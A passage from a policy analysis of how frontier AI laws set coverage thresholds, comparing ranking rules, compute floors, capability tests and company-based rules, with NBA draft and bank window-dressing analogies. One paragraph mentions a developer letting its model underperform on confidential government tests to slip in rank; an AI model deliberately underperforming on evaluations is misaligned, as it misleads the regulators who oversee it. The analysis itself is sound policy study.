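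A domestic rule on leaders can slow foreign followers by making copying harder and can give defenders early access to new abilities, but it can't make a foreign developer test a model before release. To limit the use of such models, a government has to act on the companies that host or adopt them. The committee chairs' recommendations include finding out which models are running and building an American alternative. Congress has taken up part of this in a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

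The chairs compare the situation with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are harder to find than radio equipment but easier to replace, because the work takes months and doesn't require a visit to every tower. The comparison supports acting early on sensitive uses, but it doesn't show that a model which sorts a delivery company's inventory is dangerous.

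Foreign developers may also become easier to regulate. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If a developer signs contracts with American customers, a regulator can threaten that business. Regulators might also use access to chips as leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making the newest AI chips available only to developers that take part in a frontier regulation scheme. That would work best on companies that could otherwise buy the chips, and existing export controls prevent many Chinese developers from doing so.

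Whether a smaller gap between countries is more dangerous depends on how hostile they are and how capable the one behind is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. If they are moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state uses the technology only if it catches up, so a smaller gap is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the state behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and the danger falls when it catches up. The United States and China could plausibly fit either description, so the model gives no firm reason to protect or reduce the American lead. The gap may also affect negotiation. *The IAEA Solution* argues that the state behind can sometimes agree not to pursue a dangerous technology in return for other discoveries, but when the prize is large this works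 only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

Legislators also have to decide whether foreign models count toward the threshold. Suppose a rule covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, the largest domestic run is 10^27 FLOP, and a foreign developer trains a model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If the foreign run counts, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^27 FLOP and the rule no longer covers any domestic model. If it doesn't count, the leading domestic developers keep their duties while the foreign developer, which is ahead of them, has none.

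## Whether ranking rules remove the incentive

A ranking rule limits how many domestic companies one large foreign model can push out of coverage. If the law covers the five developers with the largest training runs, a foreign developer that leaps ahead takes one place and displaces only one domestic company. The leader can no longer push everyone else out of the covered group by scaling up. But the developer in the last covered place now has a reason to drop out of the group.

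### What a set number of places fixes

If six developers' largest training runs are 50, 30, 20, 12, 8 and 6, in units of 10^26 FLOP, a distance rule that covers everyone within a factor of ten of the leader puts the line at 5 and covers all six. If the leader then trains a model with 400 units, the line rises to 40 and the rule covers only the leader. A top-five rule covers the same five developers before and after. It also keeps covering five when progress stalls, whereas a time-lag rule could then release nearly everyone from coverage.

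Under a ranking rule, the regulator also knows how many companies it will supervise, whereas Kumar and Manning expect a fixed compute threshold to cover more and more models. An agency enforcing a top-five rule can hire staff for five companies and expect that number to stay the same, though those companies might release ten or fifty models in a year.

A rule that covers the top five developers may cover too few or too many. If eight developers are within six months of the leader, the rule exempts three whose models may be nearly as dangerous as the best. If there are only three serious contenders, it also covers two companies whose models may be harmless.

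### Slipping one place

Suppose the six developers' best models score 90, 85, 80, 78, 70 and 66. The developer at 70 escapes its duties by falling just below 66. Other relative triggers might require it to fall back several months, but here it only has to let one company pass. If that company is a month behind and each month of delay loses the developer $20 million in revenue, it gives up $20 million to avoid duties that would cost it $90 million. At $100 million a month, falling behind saves money only if the two companies are less than 0.9 months apart. The leader would have to let five companies pass, which is unlikely to be worth it whatever a month of delay costs.

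When the fifth-ranked developer drops out of the top five, the sixth takes on its duties without having changed anything. Five companies must still comply, so the cost moves from one company to another. If the developer that dropped out is using a better model internally than its replacement has, the regulator is now supervising the weaker of the two companies.

Two developers can also wait for each other to release. Suppose both have finished equally good models, and the rule has room to cover only one more, which will be whichever is released first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In the standard solution, each company chooses a random time to release if the other hasn't already, and the first release comes after K/(2s) months on average, where K is the cost of the duties and s is the monthly cost of delay. If K is $90 million and s is $20 million, the average wait is 2.25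 months. Each company has an even chance of saving $90 million but loses an average of $45 million in sales, so on average neither gains by waiting. If s is $500 million, the average wait is under three days.

One benefit of displacement is that it gives the sixth developer a reason to tell the regulator if it suspects the fifth of holding back. A distance rule doesn't create this reason, because one follower's exemption adds nothing to the duties of the others.

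If the rule ranks models instead of developers, a single company can fill the whole list. The developer at 90 might sell five versions of its best model, scoring 90, 89, 88, 87 and 86, which would exempt its competitors at 85, 80, 78 and 70. A company would seldom want to exempt its rivals, but this could easily happen by accident, since leading developers sell families of related models. Filling the list could also benefit a company whose duties mostly apply to the company as a whole, because extra versions would add few duties and would push its older or more specialised models off the list.

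### Percentiles in place of places

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised fixed compute thresholds and proposed dynamic ones, such as a threshold set at some percentile of models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up her criticism that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It describes how a model can gain ability without much training compute through distillation, fine-tuning, or computing for longer while it answers. A threshold set at a percentile of training compute would miss these gains too, because it would still measure only training compute.

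A percentile rule also lets companies change which rivals are covered by releasing more models. If the rule covers the top tenth of 50 models, a leader that wants its sixth-placed rival covered can release ten trivial models, which raises the number covered from five to six. If it wants its fifth-placed rival exempt, it can release one more strong model, which pushes the rival into sixth place while the number covered stays at five. A regulator could limit this by counting only models above some minimum size, but that minimum would be a fixed threshold that someone would have to keep up to date.

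### Basketball teams that lose on purpose

No major AI law ranks developers, so the evidence on whether participants manipulate their rank comes from other fields. In the National Basketball Association (NBA), teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, and the weakest teams generally get the best chances of picking early. A team that can no longer reach the playoffs may therefore benefit from finishing lower.

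Taylor and Trogdon (2002), in *Losing to win*, compared three NBA seasons with different draft rules. According to a student thesis, *Why Losing is Winning in the National Basketball Association* (2003), they estimated each team's chance of winning each game based on the venue, both teams' records to date, and whether either team had already secured a playoff place or been eliminated.

| Season | Draft rule for teams outside the playoffs | Gain in the chance of first choice from finishing one place lower | Likelihood of losing once eliminated |
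|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Worst record first, with a coin toss for first choice | Up to 50 points | About 2.5 times higher |
| 1984–85 | Lottery with equal chances for seven teams | None | No significant difference |
| 1989–90 | Lottery weighted towards the worst of 11 teams | 1.5 points | About 2.2 times higher |

The multiples are probably odds ratios, since the method was logistic regression. If so, an eliminated team lost about 71 percent of otherwise even games in the first season and 69 percent in the last.

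Eliminated teams might also lose because their players are tired or have stopped caring. Those causes should have been present in 1984–85 too, so the lack of an effect that season is good evidence, though from only one season, that the draft was responsible. The 1989–90 result suggests that a small reward can be enough. Finishing one place lower raised a team's chance of getting the first choice by 1.5 percentage points and gave it an earlier turn in the later part of the draft.

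Choi repeated the test on the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons in *Trust the Process* and found similar results. In 2019 the league gave the three worst teams equal odds of the first draft pick, and it later added a tournament that gives struggling teams another route to the playoffs. According to The Ringer (2026), these reforms reduced deliberate losing but did not end it. The Ringer reports fines of $750,000 for the Dallas Mavericks and $100,000 for the Utah Jazz over related offences.

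The equal lottery worked because rank no longer affected the reward. An AI regulator could similarly choose five of the top ten developers at random for its most demanding inspections, so that a developer would gain nothing by slipping from fifth to sixth. But the lottery made the league's targeting worse. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'* points out that the best team outside the playoffs could win the first choice. An AI lottery could likewise pass over the most dangerous developer. It would also move the incentive to slip from fifth place to tenth, where dropping one place would save a developer half the cost of an inspection on average.

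An eliminated sports team gives up very little by losing, but an AI developer that falls in the ranking may lose customers. The comparison with sports therefore fits best where dropping one place hardly affects sales.

### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

Banks manage their position under a similar rule even though they risk losing customers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, identifies global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. It scores each bank on 13 indicators, such as cross-border lending, based on the bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital. The requirement rises at fixed scores, so this is not a pure ranking rule, but when one bank cuts back, the scores of all the others still rise.

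Suppose a single indicator totals 1,000 units worldwide, and a bank's score is its share of that total in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 12.95 units scores 129.5, just under the 130 at which it would become a G-SIB. If other banks shed five units between them, the total falls to 995 and the first bank's score rises to 130.2, although its business hasn't grown.

For years the Committee took most indicators from banks' accounts on the last day of the financial year. Behn and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks lowered their capital requirements by cutting a range of activities at year-end. Banks cut more if they had more to gain or could adjust their balance sheets more easily, and these differences probably distorted their ranking. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2023), in *Window dressing and the designation of global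 systemically important banks*, compared the year-end scores of banks in the European Union with estimates for the neighbouring quarter-ends. They estimated that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks had lower requirements because of the difference, and that three avoided designation.

Banks' business might slow in late December for other reasons, including holidays and other rules that use year-end accounts. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) accounts for this by comparing banks close to a threshold with banks further away, before and after the framework took effect in 2016. Crossing a threshold changes a bank's capital requirement by 0.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, so the banks close to one had the most to gain from a small cut in business. The study used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 for 70 banks, which accounted for 97 percent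 of the world's over-the-counter derivatives (financial contracts that firms trade directly with each other).

Before 2016 the two groups behaved much alike. Afterwards, the banks near a line cut their derivatives at year-end significantly more than the others. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the total year-end fall to the framework. That half amounts to around €30 trillion in the face value of contracts, or about 5 percent of the world total, although the indicator makes up only 6.67 percent of a bank's score. Their results for repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities, were in the same direction but less reliable.

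Three industry bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Committee that they did not consider its evidence of window-dressing robust. This is hard to accept for derivatives, because holidays affect banks near a threshold and banks far from one alike. Their joint response also casts some doubt on the hope that displaced companies will report their rivals, because window-dressing raises the scores of banks that don't do it, yet the industry bodies still disputed the evidence.

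The Basel Committee's consultation document *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed averaging most indicators over the year as a remedy. The table shows how the reported figure would change if a bank cut its derivatives by 20 percent for only the last week of the year.

| How the regulator measures | Fall in the reported figure |
|---|---|
| Value on the last day of the year | 20% |
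| Average of four quarter-ends | 5% |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 1.7% |
| Average of every day | 0.4% |

The Committee favoured daily averages, which it expected to remove the incentive entirely, but it recognised that they would mean more work for banks and that some assets are hard to value every day. It also warned that if it averaged only a few indicators, banks might start managing the rest. It published its final amendments on 16 October 2026.

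The United States is making a similar change. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed replacing several single-date measures with averages, and by 1 December it was preparing its final rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, industry groups asked the Fed not to average derivatives more often than monthly.

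American regulators also have a way to prevent displacement. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* explains that a second American scoring method divides most of a bank's figures by worldwide totals from 2012 and 2013. Because those totals are fixed, one bank's cuts don't affect another's score. The totals also go out of date, and the Federal Reserve has proposed adjusting the method every year for economic growth and inflation.

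### How an AI developer might manage its rank

Delaying a model's release is the closest an AI developer can come to a bank's temporarily shrinking, because a model keeps its score once it is released. If a regulator ranked developers every 31 December and imposed duties for the following year, a developer could hold a model back for the last week of December. If delay cost $100 million a month, the wait would cost about $23 million, compared with $90 million for the duties. This is probably the most plausible way for a developer to manage its rank, because it is cheap and looks like ordinary scheduling.

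The choice of benchmark also matters, as the conflicting estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag showed. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to look good, but a developer in fifth place could have a regulatory reason to prefer tests on which it does worse. How much this matters depends on who picks the tests. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that use non-public information, and they want auditors to be able to set their own measures.

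A developer might also let its model underperform in a test. A ranking based on confidential government tests is more vulnerable to this than one based on public benchmarks, because customers and investors would not see the poor result and the developer would lose no sales. The classified US process for measuring cyber capabilities would have this weakness if officials used it to rank developers.

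Splitting seems less likely. A company could spread its models across subsidiaries, but a law can prevent that by counting affiliates together, as California's revenue threshold does. The company could also sell specialised models that each score poorly on a general test. That would be harder to forbid, but many customers want one model that can do everything.

These possibilities follow from the incentives, not from known cases. They would also be hard to tell apart from chance, because if the fifth and sixth developers' scores differ by less than the test's margin of error, luck partly decides which of them has the duties.

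### Remedies and their costs

Ranking developers by their best model stops one company from taking every place in the ranking. The law must then specify which of a covered developer's models it applies to. If it applies only to the best one, the leader's second model, which scores 89, is exempt, while the fifth developer's best, which scores 70, is covered. Applying the law to every model that scores at least as well as the fifth developer's best closes that gap, but then the regulator can't know in advance how many models it will have to examine.

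If a rule counts unreleased models, developers can't improve their position in the ranking by delaying a release. Counting them also suits a ranking rule better than a distance rule, because a large internal model raises its own developer's rank without freeing everyone further back from the rule. Internal models can cause harm without ever reaching the public, which Brundage and colleagues give as a separate reason to look at them. But inspectors would need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and every additional person with access makes a leak more likely. A developer could also dispute what counts as a finished model, since training often continues for months.

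Averaging works less well for AI than for banks. It would remove the benefit of waiting until January, but it would also delay coverage of a developer that makes a real advance. Suppose the line is at 70 and a developer whose best model scored 60 releases one that scores 90, the best in the industry. Its 12-month average would take four months to reach 70. A new company with no earlier model would take more than nine months, and its model could be exempt for all that time even if it were the most capable in the world.

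A regulator can discourage developers from staying just outside the top five by adding them to the covered group as soon as they qualify but making them wait to leave. Suppose the duties cost $90 million a year and staying in sixth place costs $60 million a year in lost sales. With no waiting period, a developer gains $30 million a year by staying in sixth. If it must spend a full year outside the top five before its duties end, it loses $60 million in that year and needs two more years to recover the loss.

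| Years in sixth place | Lost sales so far | Duties avoided so far | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | 0 | −$60 million |
| 2 | $120 million | $90 million | −$30 million |
| 3 | $180 million | $180 million | 0 |
| 4 | $240 million | $270 million | +$30 million |

Few companies would plan to trail for over three years to save on compliance, especially in an industry that changes this quickly. But a developer content to stay sixth permanently would still save on compliance.

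Delayed exit enlarges the covered group. If a different developer drops out every three months and each stays covered for another year, the regulator supervises nine companies instead of five, which weakens the case for a ranking rule. Delayed exit also extends the duties of companies in decline, which may be the least able to afford them. The Basel Committee uses a version of delayed exit to decide which banks must report data. Its sample consists of the 75 largest banks, the previous year's global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), and any others that national supervisors add. Supervisors can drop a former G-SIB early if they agree on a compelling reason.

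Such discretion would let an AI regulator cover the sixth-ranked developer if it seemed to be holding back, or exempt the fifth if its models were plainly harmless. It would also make a developer's duties harder to predict and give it a reason to lobby the officials who decide. Even a strict ranking requires some discretion, because someone has to choose the test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers provide for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. A ranking rule never needs a new value, but it will need new tests as models reach the maximum score on the old ones, and each new test can change which developer ranks fifth.

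## Whether fixed floors and other repairs work

A ranking rule fixes how many developers the law covers, but not how capable their models are. A floor does the reverse.

### Five developers under four rules

Suppose five developers have each trained one model. Developer A then trains a second model ten times as large as its first. Later, the other four each train a second model five times as large as their first. The table gives the training compute, in FLOP, of each developer's largest model.

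| Developer | At the start | After A scales up | After the others grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 |
| B | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 | 10^28 |
| C | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| E | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |

The next table lists the developers that each of four possible rules would cover. The combined rule covers any model that reaches the floor or comes within a factor of ten of the leader.

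| Stage | Factor-of-ten rule | Top-three rule | Floor at 10^26 | Floor or distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| After A scales up | A | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| After the others grow | A, B | A, B, C | All five | All five |

When A scales up, the distance rule stops covering B and C, although neither has changed. At the last stage, neither relative rule covers D, even though D has two-thirds more compute than C had when both rules covered C. If C's first model was worth testing for dangerous abilities, D's new one is too, especially if training methods have improved since.

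The combined rule gives the same results as the floor because its threshold is always the lower of the two levels. With a factor of ten and a floor of 10^26 FLOP, the distance test covers additional models only while the leader is below 10^27. In 2023, when the largest model had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the floor alone would have covered no models, while the combined rule would have covered models down to 5 × 10^24. If a law required a model to meet both tests, the threshold would be the higher level, and D would again not be covered.

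### The incentive to stay below a floor

With a fixed floor, D can't avoid its duties by falling further behind A, and A can't remove them by training a larger model. D could avoid them only by using less compute. Using less compute would delay a fast-growing developer's duties by a few months at most, so E has little reason to cancel its jump from 8 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. But if E's customers were content with a small model, E could stay below the floor permanently and keep improving its training methods.

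A developer near the floor may also be able to stay below it by leaving some compute out of its count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a count of training compute should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, to repeat work after a crash, or to try a technique that failed. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP in its final run, 2 × 10^25 to generate data and 2 × 10^25 to repeat lost work. Counting either the data generation or the repeated work would put the model over a floor of 10^26 FLOP.

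The definition that New York took from California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that these could push a model over the line even if its original training run did not. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, but a recital in the EU's AI Act does. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond to such gaming by auditing developers' training practices, at considerable cost and with no matching gain in safety. This problem only affects models near the line. If models are spread evenly across an order of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, a dispute over whether a model used 9 × 10^25 or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would matter for about one in six of them.

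### Compute floors and capability floors

A compute floor stays fixed while the models that can be trained with that much compute become more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, for both language models and image recognition. At that rate, E could match C's original model after 27 months with no more than E's original 8 × 10^25 FLOP, or sooner with distillation.

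This weakness appeared in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, when OpenAI released a small reasoning model called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the model was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, although it beat many leading models at coding. They add that dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one.

Officials could lower the floor each year to hold it at a constant level of ability. They would have to divide it by about 2.5 every year, which would take it from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. Under the forecasts for 2028, that would nearly double the number of models above the floor. Heim and Koessler treat this rate as the fastest that could be necessary, because better defences may make a given level of ability less dangerous over time.

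A capability floor covers any model that can do a specified dangerous task, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, whatever the model cost to train. It would cover E's model as soon as E matched C in that ability. But dangerous abilities are hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to detect them, and that these properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A rule that depends on these properties also gives developers a reason not to test for them.

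Developers can also test in ways that understate a model's ability. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the threshold, and each test has an even chance of scoring it below. A developer that could run five independent tests and submit only the lowest score would avoid the rule about 97 percent of the time.

Testing everything would also be expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that without a compute filter, regulators would need thousands of evaluations of models that obviously pose no such risk, and that many startups couldn't afford the evaluations. If an evaluation costs $1 million and developers release 1,000 models a year, testing only the 20 above the filter would cost $20 million a year instead of $1 billion.

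Heim and Koessler favour using the two measures in turn, as does Transformer. A developer whose model passes the compute floor must test it, and the results decide which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler would let regulators require some precautions before the results are in, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. Making safeguards depend on test results reduces the reward for staying below the floor. If testing costs $10 million, safeguards cost $80 million and a model has a one in four chance of needing them, the expected cost of being covered is $30 million, compared with $90 million if every covered model needed safeguards. If each month of delay costs $20 million, avoiding the expected cost would justify a delay of up to 1.5 months instead of 4.5.

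The two-stage system still misses a dangerous model below the compute floor. European officials can designate such a model based on its capabilities, but New York and California have no explicit power to do so (Sexton 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). To address this problem, some versions of SB 1047 also covered models with capabilities similar to those above the compute floor, an approach Transformer calls "a bit of a fudge". Both approaches depend on someone noticing the model, probably after its release. That may be soon enough if the model is closed, but nobody can recall an open model once it has been released.

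### Paying for a growing group

At the last stage of the example, the floor covers all five developers. Maldonado warns that such growth could turn exceptional rules into ordinary ones. A legislature can give smaller developers lighter duties, raise the floor, or do both.

New York's amended law gives smaller companies lighter duties (New York State Senate, 2026). Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a risk framework and summaries of their assessments. Small developers can therefore comply cheaply, but the public learns little about what their models can do before people start using them.

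A federal bill goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets a floor of 10^26 operations and then sorts developers by their size over the previous 36 months.

| Class | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Added duties include |
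|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published risk framework and yearly independent audits |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by an organisation that the government licenses |

The bill has since changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version as one of three serious federal proposals, all of which would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

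Tiers divide the reward for staying small among several thresholds. If duties costing $90 million all begin at a single threshold, a developer that loses $20 million a month by waiting might hold back for up to 4.5 months. If a third of those duties begin at each of three thresholds, it might hold back for up to 1.5 months at each. Developers then have less reason to wait at any one threshold, but more of them are near a threshold.

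A rule could combine a fixed floor for basic duties with a relative trigger that decides who belongs in the top tier. Suppose basic duties costing $30 million apply above 10^26 FLOP, and another $60 million of duties apply to models within a factor of ten of the leader. At the last stage of the example, A and B have the full duties and C, D and E have the basic ones. A developer would still gain by trailing the leader, but it would save only the additional $60 million, enough to justify a delay of three months instead of 4.5. How well this works depends on the basic duties. D's model would be tested for dangerous abilities if they require such testing, but not if they only require D to publish the model's release date and languages.

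The other answer is to raise the floor only when there is evidence that the models this would exempt are safe. Transformer suggested setting the floor between one generation of models and the next, testing everything above it, and raising it if the tests found nothing dangerous. The law-journal article adds that better protective measures could also justify raising it. Under either test, no developer would become exempt just because the leader had advanced.

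Evidence of safety can go out of date, because developers find new ways to improve old models. The same article estimates that current methods for improving a trained model have the same effect as using five to 30 times as much training compute. Suppose regulators tested models of up to 10^27 FLOP and found them harmless, and later methods then added another gain of that size. If the gain was fivefold, a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would become as capable as the largest model tested, so regulators could safely raise the present floor of 10^26 FLOP only to 2 × 10^26. If the gain was thirtyfold, a model of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP would become that capable, and even the present floor would be too high.

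The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. They would have to aim for a level that covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, review it at least every two years, and publish their reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Basing thresholds on risk is better than basing them on the leader's progress. Officials would also have to consider algorithmic efficiency, but if efficiency gains made models below 10^26 FLOP dangerous, they could not lower the threshold to cover them.

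### Keeping an ability covered

A legislature could also keep a relative trigger but prevent its threshold from rising. Once the rule had covered models at a certain level, it would cover every later model at that level, no matter who made it or how far ahead the leader was. In the example, the distance rule's threshold starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and could never rise above that, so the rule would cover D at the last stage. E, at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, would remain exempt.

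If the measure is compute, this repair amounts to a floor set by how large the leader's model happened to be when the law took effect, and the legislature could simply choose a number instead. The repair is more useful if it applies to particular abilities. Regulators would test the leading models closely and add any new dangerous ability they found to a list, along with a standard test for it. Any later model that showed the ability on that test would be subject to the relevant duties. Abilities would stay on the list until there was evidence that society could cope with them.

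New York's law already has a feature that works this way. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model adds no risk just because a competitor's model gives the same answers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same exception. But the weapons part of its definition counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer might argue that an open-weight model had already made the assistance public.

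Permanent coverage gives developers more reason to keep an ability off the list. Suppose a leader plans to release one cheaper model with the ability each year for four years, and the duties cost $10 million per model. Under a 12-month time-lag rule, the duties might apply only to the first model, so the leader would save $10 million if regulators missed the ability. Under permanent coverage, the duties would apply to all four, so it would save $40 million. Followers would also prefer that regulators miss the ability. The regulator or an independent body therefore has to run the tests that determine what goes on the list.

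The list would also grow. If regulators added three abilities a year and removed one, it would have ten after five years, and developers would have to test each new model for all ten. Without a working procedure for removing abilities, permanent coverage would eventually have the same problem as a floor that nobody raises.

### Models derived from covered ones

Rules can also reach followers that use little compute by covering any model made from a covered one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the State Senate published in March 2025, covered every model that a developer produced by distilling a frontier model. The text that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), limited this to models whose final training run cost more than $5 million at cloud prices.

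Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments passed the second chamber on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They removed the distillation clause and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and replaced most of the original text with California's wording. The quoted objection was about vagueness in general, so it is weak evidence that anyone had judged distilled models safe.

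Followers gained less from the change than one might expect, because the duties in the June text applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A follower that made distilled models for $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to qualify. The clause would mainly have covered the cheaper versions that leading developers distil from their own models.

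It also didn't cover copies of copies, only direct copies of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defined distillation as using a larger model to help train a smaller one by supervised learning, so a follower might have escaped by training a model as large as the original or by using reinforcement learning. The copy also had to have capabilities similar to the original's, which might have excluded a model that was weak overall but kept one dangerous skill.

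The $5 million minimum would have exempted more models each year. The bill's main definition paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, which suggests a price of about $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, would have cost about $5.8 million, just above the minimum. If the price of computing halved, it would have cost about $2.9 million, well below it.

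A better clause would apply to anyone who releases a derived model and would cover copies of copies. It would also have to say how much derivation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a new model should count if a covered model discovered the architecture it uses, and what to do if people also contributed to the discovery. According to Sexton, AI wrote nearly all the code for two recent agent systems, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. If writing code counted as derivation, the clause would soon cover most new models. A narrower clause could count only models deliberately trained on more than a stated quantity of a covered model's outputs.

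Proving where the training data came from would still be difficult. A follower that used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs is unlikely to keep honest records of them. The leader may have logs, but it has a reason to exaggerate because it would benefit if a competitor were regulated. A developer could also avoid the clause by copying an exempt model.

Derivation is easier to prove when a company modifies another model's weights, because an inspector can compare the two sets. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and as a derivative if it used less. New York's amended law appears to exempt a company that downloads a covered model and modifies it slightly, because a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to pass the threshold. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that make material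 changes to frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

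They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A law that applies to the company can cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. It can also require regular reports, so nobody has to decide whether an updated model is a new one. Ball's earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argued that even thresholds that move with the frontier are a poor fit because developers now change their models almost weekly.

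This repair removes some of the incentives that relative triggers create. If the law covers everything a company makes, the leader can't exempt its cheaper models by training a larger one, and it gains nothing by dividing its work among many small models. Followers also can't escape the law by letting the leader get further ahead.

One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, an attempt to hide one would be obvious. Their answer is persuasive for subsidiaries, but less so for a company that buys data, training or a finished model from an independent supplier.

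The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They think special rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, along with heavy investment in defending critical infrastructure.

The example of the five developers shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP costs $1 billion, cost rises in proportion to compute, and each developer's yearly research budget is three times the cost of its largest run. At the start, a threshold of $1 billion in yearly research spending covers A and B. At the last stage it also covers C, which spends $1.8 billion, but not D, which spends $600 million. If the price of compute had halved by then, C would spend only $900 million and would not be covered either.

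As costs fall, a spending threshold exempts more capable models every year. A relative trigger does too, but because the leader advances. A spending threshold also rewards copying, since a follower that copies spends less on research. A revenue threshold has a different weakness because it exempts a new company with a powerful model but few customers.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act puts a developer in the strictest class only if it meets both the spending test and the earnings test, so a company that spent $20 billion and earned $4 billion over three years would fall outside that class. A law that required only one of the two would include it.

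The bill's 36-month period works better. Because it uses a running total rather than an average, a company that spends $100 million a month reaches $1 billion in ten months. If the company spent at that rate for three years and then stopped, its total would stay at or above $1 billion for another 26 months. The rule would therefore cover a fast-growing company without a long delay, and an established company would gain little from briefly cutting its spending.

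The bill counts security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a developer just below a threshold could avoid new duties by cutting its safety budget. Excluding those costs would remove that incentive, but companies would then try to label other work as safety research.

These tests apply in addition to the 10^26 FLOP floor. A large developer must publish a risk framework, but only for its frontier models, so the framework would not cover a model it distilled with 10^25 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such mixed designs as a sensible intermediate step, but this one loses much of the advantage of regulating the whole company.

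### Matching repairs to incentives

| Repair | Incentive it weakens | Incentive it leaves | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
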